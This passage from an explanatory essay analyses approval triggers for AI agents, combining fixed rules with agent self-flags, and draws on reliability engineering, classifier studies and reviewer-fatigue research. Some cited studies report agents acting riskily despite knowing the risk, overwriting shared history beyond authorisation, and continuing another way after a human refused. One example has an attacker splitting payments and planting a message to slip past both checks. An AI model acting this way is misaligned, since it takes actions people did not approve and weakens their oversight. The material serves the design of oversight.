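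It is also doubtful how far these results apply to flags in general. OpenAI wrote a policy on which actions need confirmation, trained its models on examples of actions that do and don't, and tested them on categories from that policy. So the agents were largely applying a list written by people, using a model instead of code to recognise the cases. The operations agent needs flags mainly for actions that nobody put on a list, such as revoking the payroll key. A recall of 91% on listed actions is weak evidence of how often it would notice unlisted ones.

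Watch Mode supplemented the confirmations with a fixed rule based on context. When ChatGPT agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, Watch Mode switched on for the rest of the task and paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. It didn't depend on the agent judging an action consequential, so it could still help when a confirmation was missing. However, it only required the user to be present, so a user who kept the window open without reading it would have let a mistaken email through.

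All these figures are more than a year old, and OpenAI has since released several generations of models and kept working on the same problems. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes a section on avoiding accidental destruction of data. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has one too, along with a section on user confirmations during computer use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, developers can now write their own confirmation policies for different levels of risk tolerance, which lets them move the threshold in the formula. A single recall figure for a model is therefore less informative than it was in 2025, because it applies only to the confirmation policy used in the test.

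### Knowing the risk and acting anyway

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a lack of knowledge about the danger is rarely the reason an agent fails to flag an action. They had agents carry out tasks with simulated tools and collected the runs in which an agent did something risky. Removing duplicates and filtering by hand left 328 cases, and they tested nine models on each case in three ways.

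In the knowledge test, the model read a short, abstract description of an agent's behavior, such as deleting files from a full disk without checking whether they mattered, and classified it as risky or safe. In the identification test, it read the full record of the run and made the same classification. In the execution test, it took over the task just before the risky step and chose how to proceed. Another language model graded the result, and only the highest safety score counted as a pass.

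On average, the models recognised the risk in more than 98% of the abstract descriptions and 78.2% of the full records, but acted safely in only 13.3% of the cases. The table shows four of the models and their execution results after two attempts to improve them.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety instructions | Execution with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
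| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

Tang and colleagues deliberately selected cases in which an agent had already gone wrong, so the 13.3% doesn't estimate how often agents behave safely in ordinary work. The knowledge and identification scores may be inflated, because every case was risky and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The records in the identification test also showed the risky action and what followed, while in the execution test the model had to foresee the risk. Some of the gap between the two scores therefore comes from hindsight.

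As the last two columns show, safety instructions alone raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 9.1% to 53.6%, although they didn't make the model more capable. The verifier, a separate call to the same model, read an abstract summary of the situation and criticised the proposed action before it ran. This brought the rate to 72.3%. The model evidently had much of the knowledge it needed but didn't use it while working on the task. In terms of the formula, it could estimate *p* and *L* reasonably well when asked, but nothing in the task prompted it to.

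All nine models date from early 2025 or before. Tang and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's general capability and the size of its gap between identifying a risk and acting safely, which gives some reason to doubt that more capable models will close the gap automatically. But nine is a small sample, and developers have since trained models much more heavily to work as agents.

### Looking for reasons not to act

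If a model uses its knowledge when asked, the harness could ask every time. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a procedure called BlackSwan. It makes the agent look for evidence that an action is wrong, whereas earlier methods mostly look for evidence that it is right. In the paper's example, an agent splitting a dinner bill among the people who attended can confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who cancelled by message.

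Before any action that changes something, the agent predicts what the action will accomplish. It then lists specific ways the action could go wrong, each tied to a part of the code it is about to run. It can investigate only after the list is final, and only with read-only actions. If it confirms any suspicion, the harness blocks the action and the agent drafts another. For the payroll key, the agent might suspect that another program still uses the key, check the access log, and find the payroll program there.

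Oh and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a simulated environment with nine everyday apps. On its 417 harder tasks, an agent based on the model Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% without checking and 84.7% with BlackSwan. The best competing method, which looks for supporting evidence, reached 69.8%. BlackSwan still reached 81.5% with the model's extended reasoning switched off, so the gain doesn't come only from longer reasoning.

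The order of the steps also mattered. In a separate comparison, also without extended reasoning, the agent completed 81.6% of the tasks when it wrote down its suspicions before investigating and 72.7% when it formed them along the way. Asking what could be wrong instead of what had to be true raised the completion rate by 5.6 points when the agent wrote its list first, but by only 0.1 points when it didn't. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent that raises and checks doubts in a single step tends to choose doubts that are easy to settle.

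These results measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and BlackSwan never consults a person. Using its rejections as flags would take some care, because the agent rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked. If a company sent every rejection to a reviewer, more than half of the checked actions would need human review. Most of those reviews would be unnecessary, because the agent can often correct the action itself.

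Suspicions that the agent can't settle seem better suited to flags. BlackSwan currently lets an action run if the agent has neither confirmed nor dismissed a suspicion about it. That is reasonable when the doubt concerns a possible network failure, but less so when the agent suspects that another program uses a key and can't access the log it needs to check. Oh and colleagues propose a related extension in which the agent asks the user when ambiguous instructions keep raising the same suspicion.

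On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as an agent without checks, but used 1.5 to 9.4 times as much computing. It checks only the actions the agent proposes, so if the agent revokes a key and forgets to issue the replacement, there is no second action to check.

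## How misses and false alarms combine

Suppose the operations company has measured both halves of its trigger over the 10,000 actions, of which 100 are consequential and 9,900 harmless. The fixed criteria miss 30% of the consequential actions and raise false alarms on 2% of the harmless ones. The agent's flags miss 20% and raise false alarms on 3%. The combined error rates depend on these four numbers and on how often both halves err on the same action.

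### If the errors are independent

The errors are independent if knowing that the criteria missed an action makes it no more or less likely that the agent missed it too. A disjunctive trigger lets a consequential action through only when both halves miss it. If the criteria have miss rate *m*₁ and the flags have miss rate *m*₂, the combined miss rate is therefore

*m*₁ × *m*₂

Here that is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 of the 100 consequential actions.

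False alarms work the other way, because one objection is enough to cause a request. A harmless action runs undisturbed only if neither half objects, so with false-alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂ the combined rate is

1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)

This comes to 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.0494, or about 489 of the 9,900 harmless actions.

| Trigger | Consequential actions caught | False alarms | Requests | Share of requests that are consequential |
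|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria alone | 70 | 198 | 268 | 26% |
| Flags alone | 80 | 297 | 377 | 21% |
| Either one | 94 | 489 | 583 | 16% |

The misses fall from 20 with the better half alone to 6 with both. The false alarms total almost 495, the sum of the two halves' separate counts. The total is lower only because both halves flag about six of the same harmless actions, and each of those produces one request instead of two.

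Adding flags to the fixed criteria creates 315 more requests, of which 24 are for consequential actions, or about 13 extra requests for each additional consequential action caught. A third independent check as good as the flags would catch about five of the six remaining consequential actions, but it would take about 60 extra requests for each one, because it would have far fewer consequential actions left to catch and about as many other actions to flag by mistake.

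The results also depend heavily on how rare consequential actions are. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were consequential, the same error rates would produce about 503 requests, only nine of them for consequential actions.

### How much the overlap can matter

If the errors aren't independent, the number of shared misses could be anything from 0 to 20. It is zero if the agent flags all 30 actions that the criteria miss, and its own 20 misses all fall among the 70 that the criteria catch. It is 20 if the criteria also miss everything that the agent misses. In that case the criteria catch nothing that the agent doesn't flag, and flags alone would do just as well on misses. In general, the combined miss rate lies between

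max(0, *m*₁ + *m*₂ − 1) and min(*m*₁, *m*₂)

so a disjunctive trigger never misses more than the better of its halves.

Within this range, one extra term gives the exact answer. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, derive it for two computer programs that run on the same inputs, but it applies to any two checks:

combined miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + Cov

Cov is the covariance of the two checks' misses. It is positive if they tend to miss the same actions and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. If the agent misses half of the 30 actions that the criteria miss, there are 15 shared misses instead of 6, and the covariance is 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09. The agent's overall miss rate is still 20% if it misses five of the other 70 actions.

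How much an agent's flags help therefore depends on its miss rate for the actions that no criterion covers, and its overall miss rate can be a poor guide to that. Suppose the company could switch to an agent that misses 40% of all consequential actions, but only three of those 30. Its overall miss rate would be twice as high as the first agent's, yet it would cut the shared misses from 15 to 3. The first agent may score better overall because it flags large payments, which the payment rule stops anyway.

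### Why separate checks fail together

Reliability engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that two programs from separate teams would rarely fail at the same time. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that keeping the teams apart doesn't make the failures independent. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programs come from programmers chosen at random, both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

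average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Unless every input is equally difficult, the variance is positive and the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if they were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. The true figure is 26%, because a tail on one coin makes the second condition more likely.

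The difference can be much larger when most inputs are easy. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, so all failures occur in the other 1%. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but in the example they do so 0.37% of the time.

Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 programs written to one specification and ran them on a million test cases. Simultaneous failures were clearly more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently. But when they grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. A second check can therefore be well worth having even when the multiplication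 rule overstates its value. The results varied a lot, though, and some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

The teams in Eckhardt and Lee's model all find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that work by different methods, so that an input can be difficult for one and easy for the other. The variance then becomes a covariance between two measures of difficulty. This covariance can be negative, so in theory two such programs could fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

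This fits fixed criteria and flags better, since a manager writing rules in advance and an agent looking at one action in context face different difficulties. Suppose 50 of the company's consequential actions are ordinary, such as payments, and 50 are obscure, such as changes to settings. The criteria miss 10% of the ordinary actions and 50% of the obscure ones. Assume that errors are independent within each group, and compare two agents that both miss 20% overall.

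| Agent | Misses among ordinary actions | Misses among obscure actions | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds obscure actions harder | 5% | 35% | 9 |
| Finds ordinary actions harder | 35% | 5% | 3 |

With the first agent, nearly all the shared misses are obscure actions (50 × 0.5 × 0.35 = 8.75). An agent that flags mainly unfamiliar situations could have the second profile, but a company would need to measure this before relying on it. Littlewood and colleagues know of one experiment with a negative correlation, which they call rather contrived. In 2001 they saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

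### Causes of shared misses

Sometimes the manager who wrote the criteria and the agent lack the same information. For example, both may be unaware that a nightly program uses the "retention_days" setting to delete old records. Neither better rules nor a more careful agent would help much until somebody writes that fact down.

The fixed criteria and the agent's flags can also miss the same actions because they have a common source. If a company has the same model draft the criteria and run the agent, both may miss an action that the model doesn't recognise as dangerous. If a developer copies the criteria into the agent's instructions as examples of what to flag, the agent might treat them as the whole list and miss whatever the criteria miss.

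Shared machinery is another cause. Both halves need the harness to hold the action. If the developer hasn't connected a tool to an approval function, as can happen in Roitman's sample harness, a matching criterion and a flag both come to nothing. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give such common causes a term of their own. If *C* is the probability that a common cause defeats both checks, and *D* is the probability that both fail for other reasons, the total is

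*C* + (1 − *C*) × *D*

Suppose 2% of the company's consequential actions go through a tool that nobody connected. The combined miss rate then rises from 6% to about 7.9%. Halving the miss rates of both the fixed criteria and the agent's flags would reduce *D* from 6% to 1.5%, but the total would still be about 3.5%, and the unconnected tool would account for most of it.

Attackers cause shared misses on purpose. Someone who knows about the $5,000 rule can ask for four payments of $4,500 and plant a message telling the agent that the supplier has agreed to instalments. The 6% figure is an average over the agent's ordinary work, so it doesn't apply to actions chosen to get past both the fixed criteria and the agent's own flags.

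### Overlap on harmless actions

Among harmless actions, overlap is useful. The monthly rent of $5,400 matches the payment rule, and if the agent flags it as well, the reviewer still gets only one request. The false-alarm rate with overlap is

1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) − Cov

where Cov is now the covariance of the two halves' false alarms. Depending on the overlap, the company could have anywhere from 297 to 495 false alarms. If the agent flags half of the 198 harmless actions that the criteria stop, the total is 198 + 297 − 99 = 396, compared with 489 under independence.

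Ideally, two checks would miss different consequential actions and falsely flag the same harmless ones. This is hard to arrange because whatever makes two checks similar is likely to increase both kinds of overlap. Suppose the company's checks both miss the same 15 consequential actions and together raise 396 false alarms. The reviewer then gets 481 requests, of which 85 (18%) are for consequential actions. That share is slightly higher than the 16% under independence, even though nine more consequential actions go through without review. A manager who judged the trigger by this share alone would pick the one that misses more consequential actions.

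### A test with people and a classifier

Measuring overlap means running both checks on the same actions and recording each pair of results. Anthropic did this in 2026 with a different pair of checks, comparing human approval of commands with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that they were under evaluation but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic gives enough of the counts to work out the rest by subtraction:

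| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A trigger that fires when either the testers or the classifier flag a command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands and missed 110. Separately, the testers let through 86.4% of the commands and the classifier 11.0%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 100 commands, and the combined trigger would have stopped about 953.

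The ten extra misses matter because the classifier allowed only 116 commands, so there could have been at most 116 shared misses. With independent errors, the testers would have caught about 16 of those commands, but they caught 6. They rejected 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed, so they were weakest where a second check was most needed.

On a standard statistical test, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 200 studies. That calculation treats every command as a separate piece of evidence, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, a single command that both the testers and the classifier misjudged could explain much of the gap.

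The testers were acting as reviewers and the classifier was judging another model's actions, so neither check was a fixed criterion or an agent's own flag. The commands were all clearly dangerous, so the study gives no false-alarm rate and leaves out actions that look routine, like the tax-rate change. The testers' average was also low partly because they did worse as the session went on. For these reasons, a company can't use the counts to predict how much it would gain by adding flags to its rules. But the counts do give some reason to doubt the multiplication rule, because the misses overlapped even though a person and a program are very different checks.

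### Requiring both checks to object

The two formulas swap for a conjunctive trigger, which requires both a matching criterion and a flag. If errors are independent, its false-alarm rate is *f*₁ × *f*₂ and its miss rate is 1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂). If the operations company used this trigger, the reviewer would get about 62 requests, 56 of them for consequential actions. The other 44 consequential actions would go ahead without review.

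Claude Code's classifier makes this trade in two stages. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first stage answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it objects, the second stage looks at the same input again and reasons about it before deciding. The classifier blocks the action only if the second stage objects too. Anthropic measured the first stage alone and then both together:

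| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms. It also cleared about 11% of the unauthorised actions that the first stage had caught, reducing the share caught from 93.4% to 83%. The second stage ran only on actions that the first had stopped, so these percentages don't assume that the two stages' errors are independent, and they don't show what the second stage would have caught among the actions that the first let through.

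The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also exclude unauthorised actions that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone identified it afterwards. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions as people do, its true miss rate is higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and Claude might then overwrite the shared version history, which the request doesn't authorise. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

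The conjunctive design suits Anthropic's purpose of offering something safer to users who would otherwise switch off permission prompts. Claude usually tries another approach after a block, so a false alarm often leads only to a retry. Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

A company could also use conjunction for the flags alone. A second model would check each flag before it reached the reviewer, and the fixed criteria would work as before:

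A(*a*) = R(*a*) ∨ (F(*a*) ∧ S(*a*))

where S(*a*) means that the second model agrees with the flag. Suppose this model performed like the second stage of Anthropic's classifier, discarding 95% of the false flags and 11% of the correct ones. With errors otherwise independent, false alarms would fall from 489 to about 212, and shared misses would rise from 6 to about 9. Those rates come from a different system, so the result is only an illustration. But the second model could never cancel a fixed criterion, which means that the floor would stay in place.

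The second model's accuracy would depend partly on what it reads. Anthropic removes Claude's own messages from the classifier's input so that Claude can't persuade it to approve an action, and removes the results that tools return. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on the unauthorised actions. But without them, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found the name of a job in a query or made it up.

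A fault on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows how requiring two conditions at once can suppress a correct alarm. Littlewood and Rushby recount that the aircraft was flying from Hong Kong to London when two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers shared the job of moving fuel between tanks. The system used the one rated healthier, but that computer's commands never reached the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but its signal triggered a warning only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the device be able to trigger the warning on its own.

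### One-out-of-two voting

Safety engineers have used disjunctive triggers for decades. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor on its own. Engineers call this one-out-of-two voting. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that they contain no faults. The secondary system does much less and is hard-wired, so it doesn't depend on software.

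Littlewood and Rushby analyse missed and false shutdowns separately, because a missed shutdown can happen only when the reactor needs to shut down, which is rare, whereas a false one can happen at any other time. They multiply the rate of each failure by the loss it causes and add the results. The same calculation works for the operations company. Adding flags to the fixed criteria prevents 24 misses and causes 291 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if an average miss causes more than about 12 times as much loss as an average false alarm.

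One-out-of-two voting works best when stopping is safe. Stopping was unsafe on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, when an automatic reset blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The Airbus A300 was rolling quickly, and a monitor that treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data triggered the reset.

It is usually safe for an agent to wait for approval. But if the operations agent discovers that a thief is using one of the company's access keys, the thief can keep using it until a reviewer approves the revocation. A rule that required approval for all revocations would then do harm even though it worked as intended. The company might need somebody on call for such requests, or a way to suspend a key temporarily without approval.

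### A check that may be perfect

Sizewell's secondary system also raised the theoretical question of whether engineers can multiply probabilities without knowing the covariance when a check is so simple that it may contain no faults. Littlewood and Rushby prove that they can, as long as they use the right probabilities.

A is the complicated system and B is the simple one. *p*A is the probability that A fails when the reactor needs to shut down. *p*B is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail to shut the reactor down in at least one situation where it should. This is different from the probability that B fails on a particular occasion.

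If B is perfect, the reactor always shuts down when necessary. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. The chance that both fail is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect is a permanent fact about its design, so a failure of A on one occasion makes it no more or less likely. The two probabilities therefore multiply:

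probability that both fail ≤ *p*A × *p*B

Varying difficulty, which makes failures correlated in Eckhardt and Lee's model, doesn't affect this result. A difficult situation may make A more likely to fail, but it can't make a perfect B imperfect.

The engineers still have to estimate the two probabilities, and those estimates can depend on each other. If A fails in testing, an engineer may suspect that both teams misunderstood the requirements and become less confident that B is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, likewise separate the dependence that the product rule handles from the remaining uncertainty. Littlewood and Rushby include such doubts in the common-cause term *C*. In their example, *p*A is one in 1,000, *p*B is one in 100 and *C* is one in 100,000, so *C* contributes half of the total of about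 two in 100,000.

A rule such as "payments above $5,000 need approval" takes only a few lines of code, so it is a good candidate for B, with the agent's flags as A. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that the code for its fixed criteria has a fault, and the agent fails to flag 20% of the actions those criteria cover. The chance that a covered action gets past both is then at most 0.2 × 0.01, or one in 500.

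But this applies only to the 70 consequential actions that match a criterion, because even perfect code can't catch actions the criteria don't cover. If "perfect" meant catching every consequential action, the company would already know that its criteria are imperfect, so *p*B would be 1 and the bound would be no better than the agent's own miss rate.

The monitor on Flight 903 had the same limitation. It correctly detected roll rates above its limit, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of faulty data when the aircraft really was rolling. Littlewood and Rushby considered including the choice of what to monitor in the probability of perfection, but rejected the idea. A sign like this works better in some situations than in others, so its quality is a matter of reliability. The payment rule also works in some situations better than others, since it catches single transfers but not split ones.

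With *c* as the share of consequential actions that the criteria cover, the company's overall miss rate is at most

*c* × *m*c × *p*B + (1 − *c*) × *m*u

where *m*c and *m*u are the agent's miss rates on covered and uncovered actions. If both are 20%, this gives 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0614, or about 6.1 misses. The code accounts for 0.14 of them, and the uncovered actions for the other six. Proving the code correct would therefore save at most 0.14 misses per 10,000 actions. A new criterion that covered 10 of the 30 uncovered actions would save about two, and halving the agent's miss rate on the uncovered actions would save three.

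## What extra requests do to the reviewer

With both halves of its trigger, the operations company sends 94 of its 100 consequential actions to review instead of 70. But a request only gives the reviewer a chance to say no. If the agent asks to revoke the payroll key by mistake and the reviewer approves, the staff go unpaid, just as if it had never asked.

### Protection and the break-even point

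Let *C* be the trigger's catch rate, the share of consequential actions that it sends to review, and let *q* be the share of harmful requests that the reviewer rejects. If the trigger catches harmful actions as often as other consequential ones, the share of harmful actions that the company stops is

protection = *C* × *q*

If *q* stayed the same, adding flags to the fixed criteria would raise protection by about a third. But flags also raise the number of requests from 268 to 583, and a reviewer with more to read may read each request less carefully. Flags therefore help only if

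0.94 × *q*(583) > 0.70 × *q*(268)

which means that the reviewer has to keep at least 70/94, or 74.5%, of the rejection rate held at 268 requests. Someone who rejects 80% of harmful requests at the lower load would have to reject at least 60% at the higher one.

The condition is stricter when the fixed criteria and the agent's flags miss the same actions. If both miss the same 15 of 100 consequential actions, instead of the same 6, the trigger catches 85, and the reviewer has to keep 82% of the original rate.

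### How rejection rates fall

The most direct evidence on *q* comes from the study of 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic reports that the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop is a difference between people who saw it early and other people who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't say how many were in each group.

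With these figures, the fixed criteria alone would give a protection of 70% × 17% = 11.9%, and the combined trigger would give 94% × 5% = 4.7%. With the combined trigger, the company would catch 24 more of every 100 consequential actions but stop fewer than half as many harmful ones.

This is an illustration, because the study doesn't report rates for 268 or 583 requests. It also assumes that the reviewer passes the 50th prompt only because of the flags. If one person answered all the requests in a single sitting, most decisions would come after the 50th prompt with or without flags. With a rate of 5% in both cases, flags would raise protection from 3.5% to 4.7%. If the company spread the requests over 20 working days, the reviewer would get about 13 a day without flags and 29 with them, and might never reach the 50th prompt in one sitting.

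A simple model of fatigue shows how much the timing matters. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assumes that a reviewer judges the ℓ-th request correctly with probability

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *K*))

where *K* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With *K* = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, gets two percentage points worse with each further one, and levels off at 20% from the 65th. The table applies this formula to the company's trigger. It assumes that harmful requests are equally likely at any point in a sitting and that the reviewer recovers fully between sittings.

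| Requests per sitting, without and with flags | Protection without flags | Protection with flags |
|---|---|---|
| 13 and 29 | 70% | 93% |
| 40 and 87 | 66% | 57% |
| 268 and 583 | 23% | 25% |

Flags do harm only in the middle row, because the reviewer hardly tires in short sittings and is exhausted by very long ones with or without the flags.

Turan used the model to simulate a reviewer for 125 coding-agent actions, mostly hard cases. With *K* = 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to review, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when every action went to review. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from real people, so the simulation shows what fatigue could do but not how large the effect is.

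Fresh reviewers also make no mistakes in Turan's model, whereas Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Most of the testers' failures had some cause other than a long run of prompts, so fewer prompts alone would not have made them good reviewers.

### What approval rates leave open

An approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers are approving requests by reflex. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click through by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose 10 of the operations company's 583 requests are for harmful actions. A perfect reviewer would reject those 10 and approve 98.3% of the requests. A reviewer who rejected 10 requests at random would have the same approval rate but would usually stop no harmful actions.

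The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is evidence that they read the plans. It is weaker evidence that they would notice a dangerous plan, because people can also reject a plan that is clumsy or isn't what they wanted.

A change in approval rates over time is somewhat more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the least experience to 42.4% in the tenth where they had the most. The rise was smaller between the early and late halves of each reviewer's own history, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

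The reviewers also made 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, down from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approval of pull requests written by humans fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, and better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the queue was longer and not because reviewers read more slowly.

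Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, which fits habituation. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusal. The protection formula assumes that a rejection stops the harm, which is not true if the agent can get the same result another way.

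Too many requests can also make people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 incident reports partly to user review. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds per session. The collection contains only incidents, so it doesn't show how often switching off prompts leads to harm. But once a user switches them off, *q* is zero for both the fixed criteria and the flags.

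### Comparing three permission designs

For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands in August 2026. All of them were given the same 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, and the other seven were overreach: actions that went beyond the tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

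One group approved or denied every action. The second group reviewed only the ten actions that a model had marked in advance as needing approval, which included all seven cases of overreach. Members of the third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

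| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach stopped | Overreach approved when asked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% | 142 s |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 54% | 46% | 120 s |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% | 129 s |

The user-written rules did badly even though they caught 94% of the group's 245 cases of overreach. They blocked 31 cases and sent 199 to the participants, who approved 133 of them. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later.

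Yan's study can't explain why this group approved so many requests. Some of the more cautious participants had "never" rules that blocked certain actions before a prompt appeared, so the people who did see those prompts may have been more permissive. But preferences don't explain every approval. In 56 cases, participants' rules asked them to approve an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

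For a company worried about fatigue, the more useful comparison is between approving every action and automated review. Both groups decided on the same seven cases of overreach, but the automated-review group answered eight fewer other prompts. If the number of prompts had been the problem, this group should have rejected more overreach. It rejected slightly less, though the difference could easily be chance. Answering all 18 prompts took less than two and a half minutes on average, so the study can't show how reviewers would handle the hundredth prompt.

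The actions had no real consequences, and some of the overreach was mild. At least 84% of each group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many users might welcome. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group only, but among participants recruited before that, the gap between the rules group and the group asked to approve every action was similar, at 25 percentage points. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a company can't rely on reviewers to notice that a design protects them poorly.

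### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. According to *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, earlier studies found that more than 70% of alarms in adult intensive care, and more than 90% in children's intensive care, were irrelevant to patient safety. The company's combined trigger is in the same range, since 84% of its requests were for harmless actions.

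*Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 publications. It defines alarm fatigue as a gradual loss of responsiveness in staff who hear frequent alarms or alarms that need no action. False alarms make staff distrust the monitors, and even correct alarms can cause fatigue if there are too many. Staff then respond late or inadequately, turn the volume down or switch alarms off. The review didn't assess the quality of the studies, and most of those that measured alarm fatigue used questionnaires. It is therefore better evidence that staff experience the problem than of how much harm the problem does.

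*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly staff responded to patient monitors in three Swedish emergency departments. Over two months, the monitors produced 396,011 alarms, 85% of them for technical faults such as a loose electrode. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. Responses to severe alarms slowed by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour, while responses to less severe alarms slowed by the same amount for about every five. Staff seem to protect their response to the alarms they consider most important. The equipment may also contribute to the gap in response times, because the less severe alarms go silent by themselves if the patient's readings return to normal.

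The comparison between alarms and approval requests is limited because a nurse who ignores an alarm leaves the patient without help, while a reviewer who ignores a request leaves the action undone, which is usually safe. Fatigue harms an approval system when reviewers answer too quickly, so a company that measured only their response speed could mistake careless approval for good performance.

### Showing which half triggered the request

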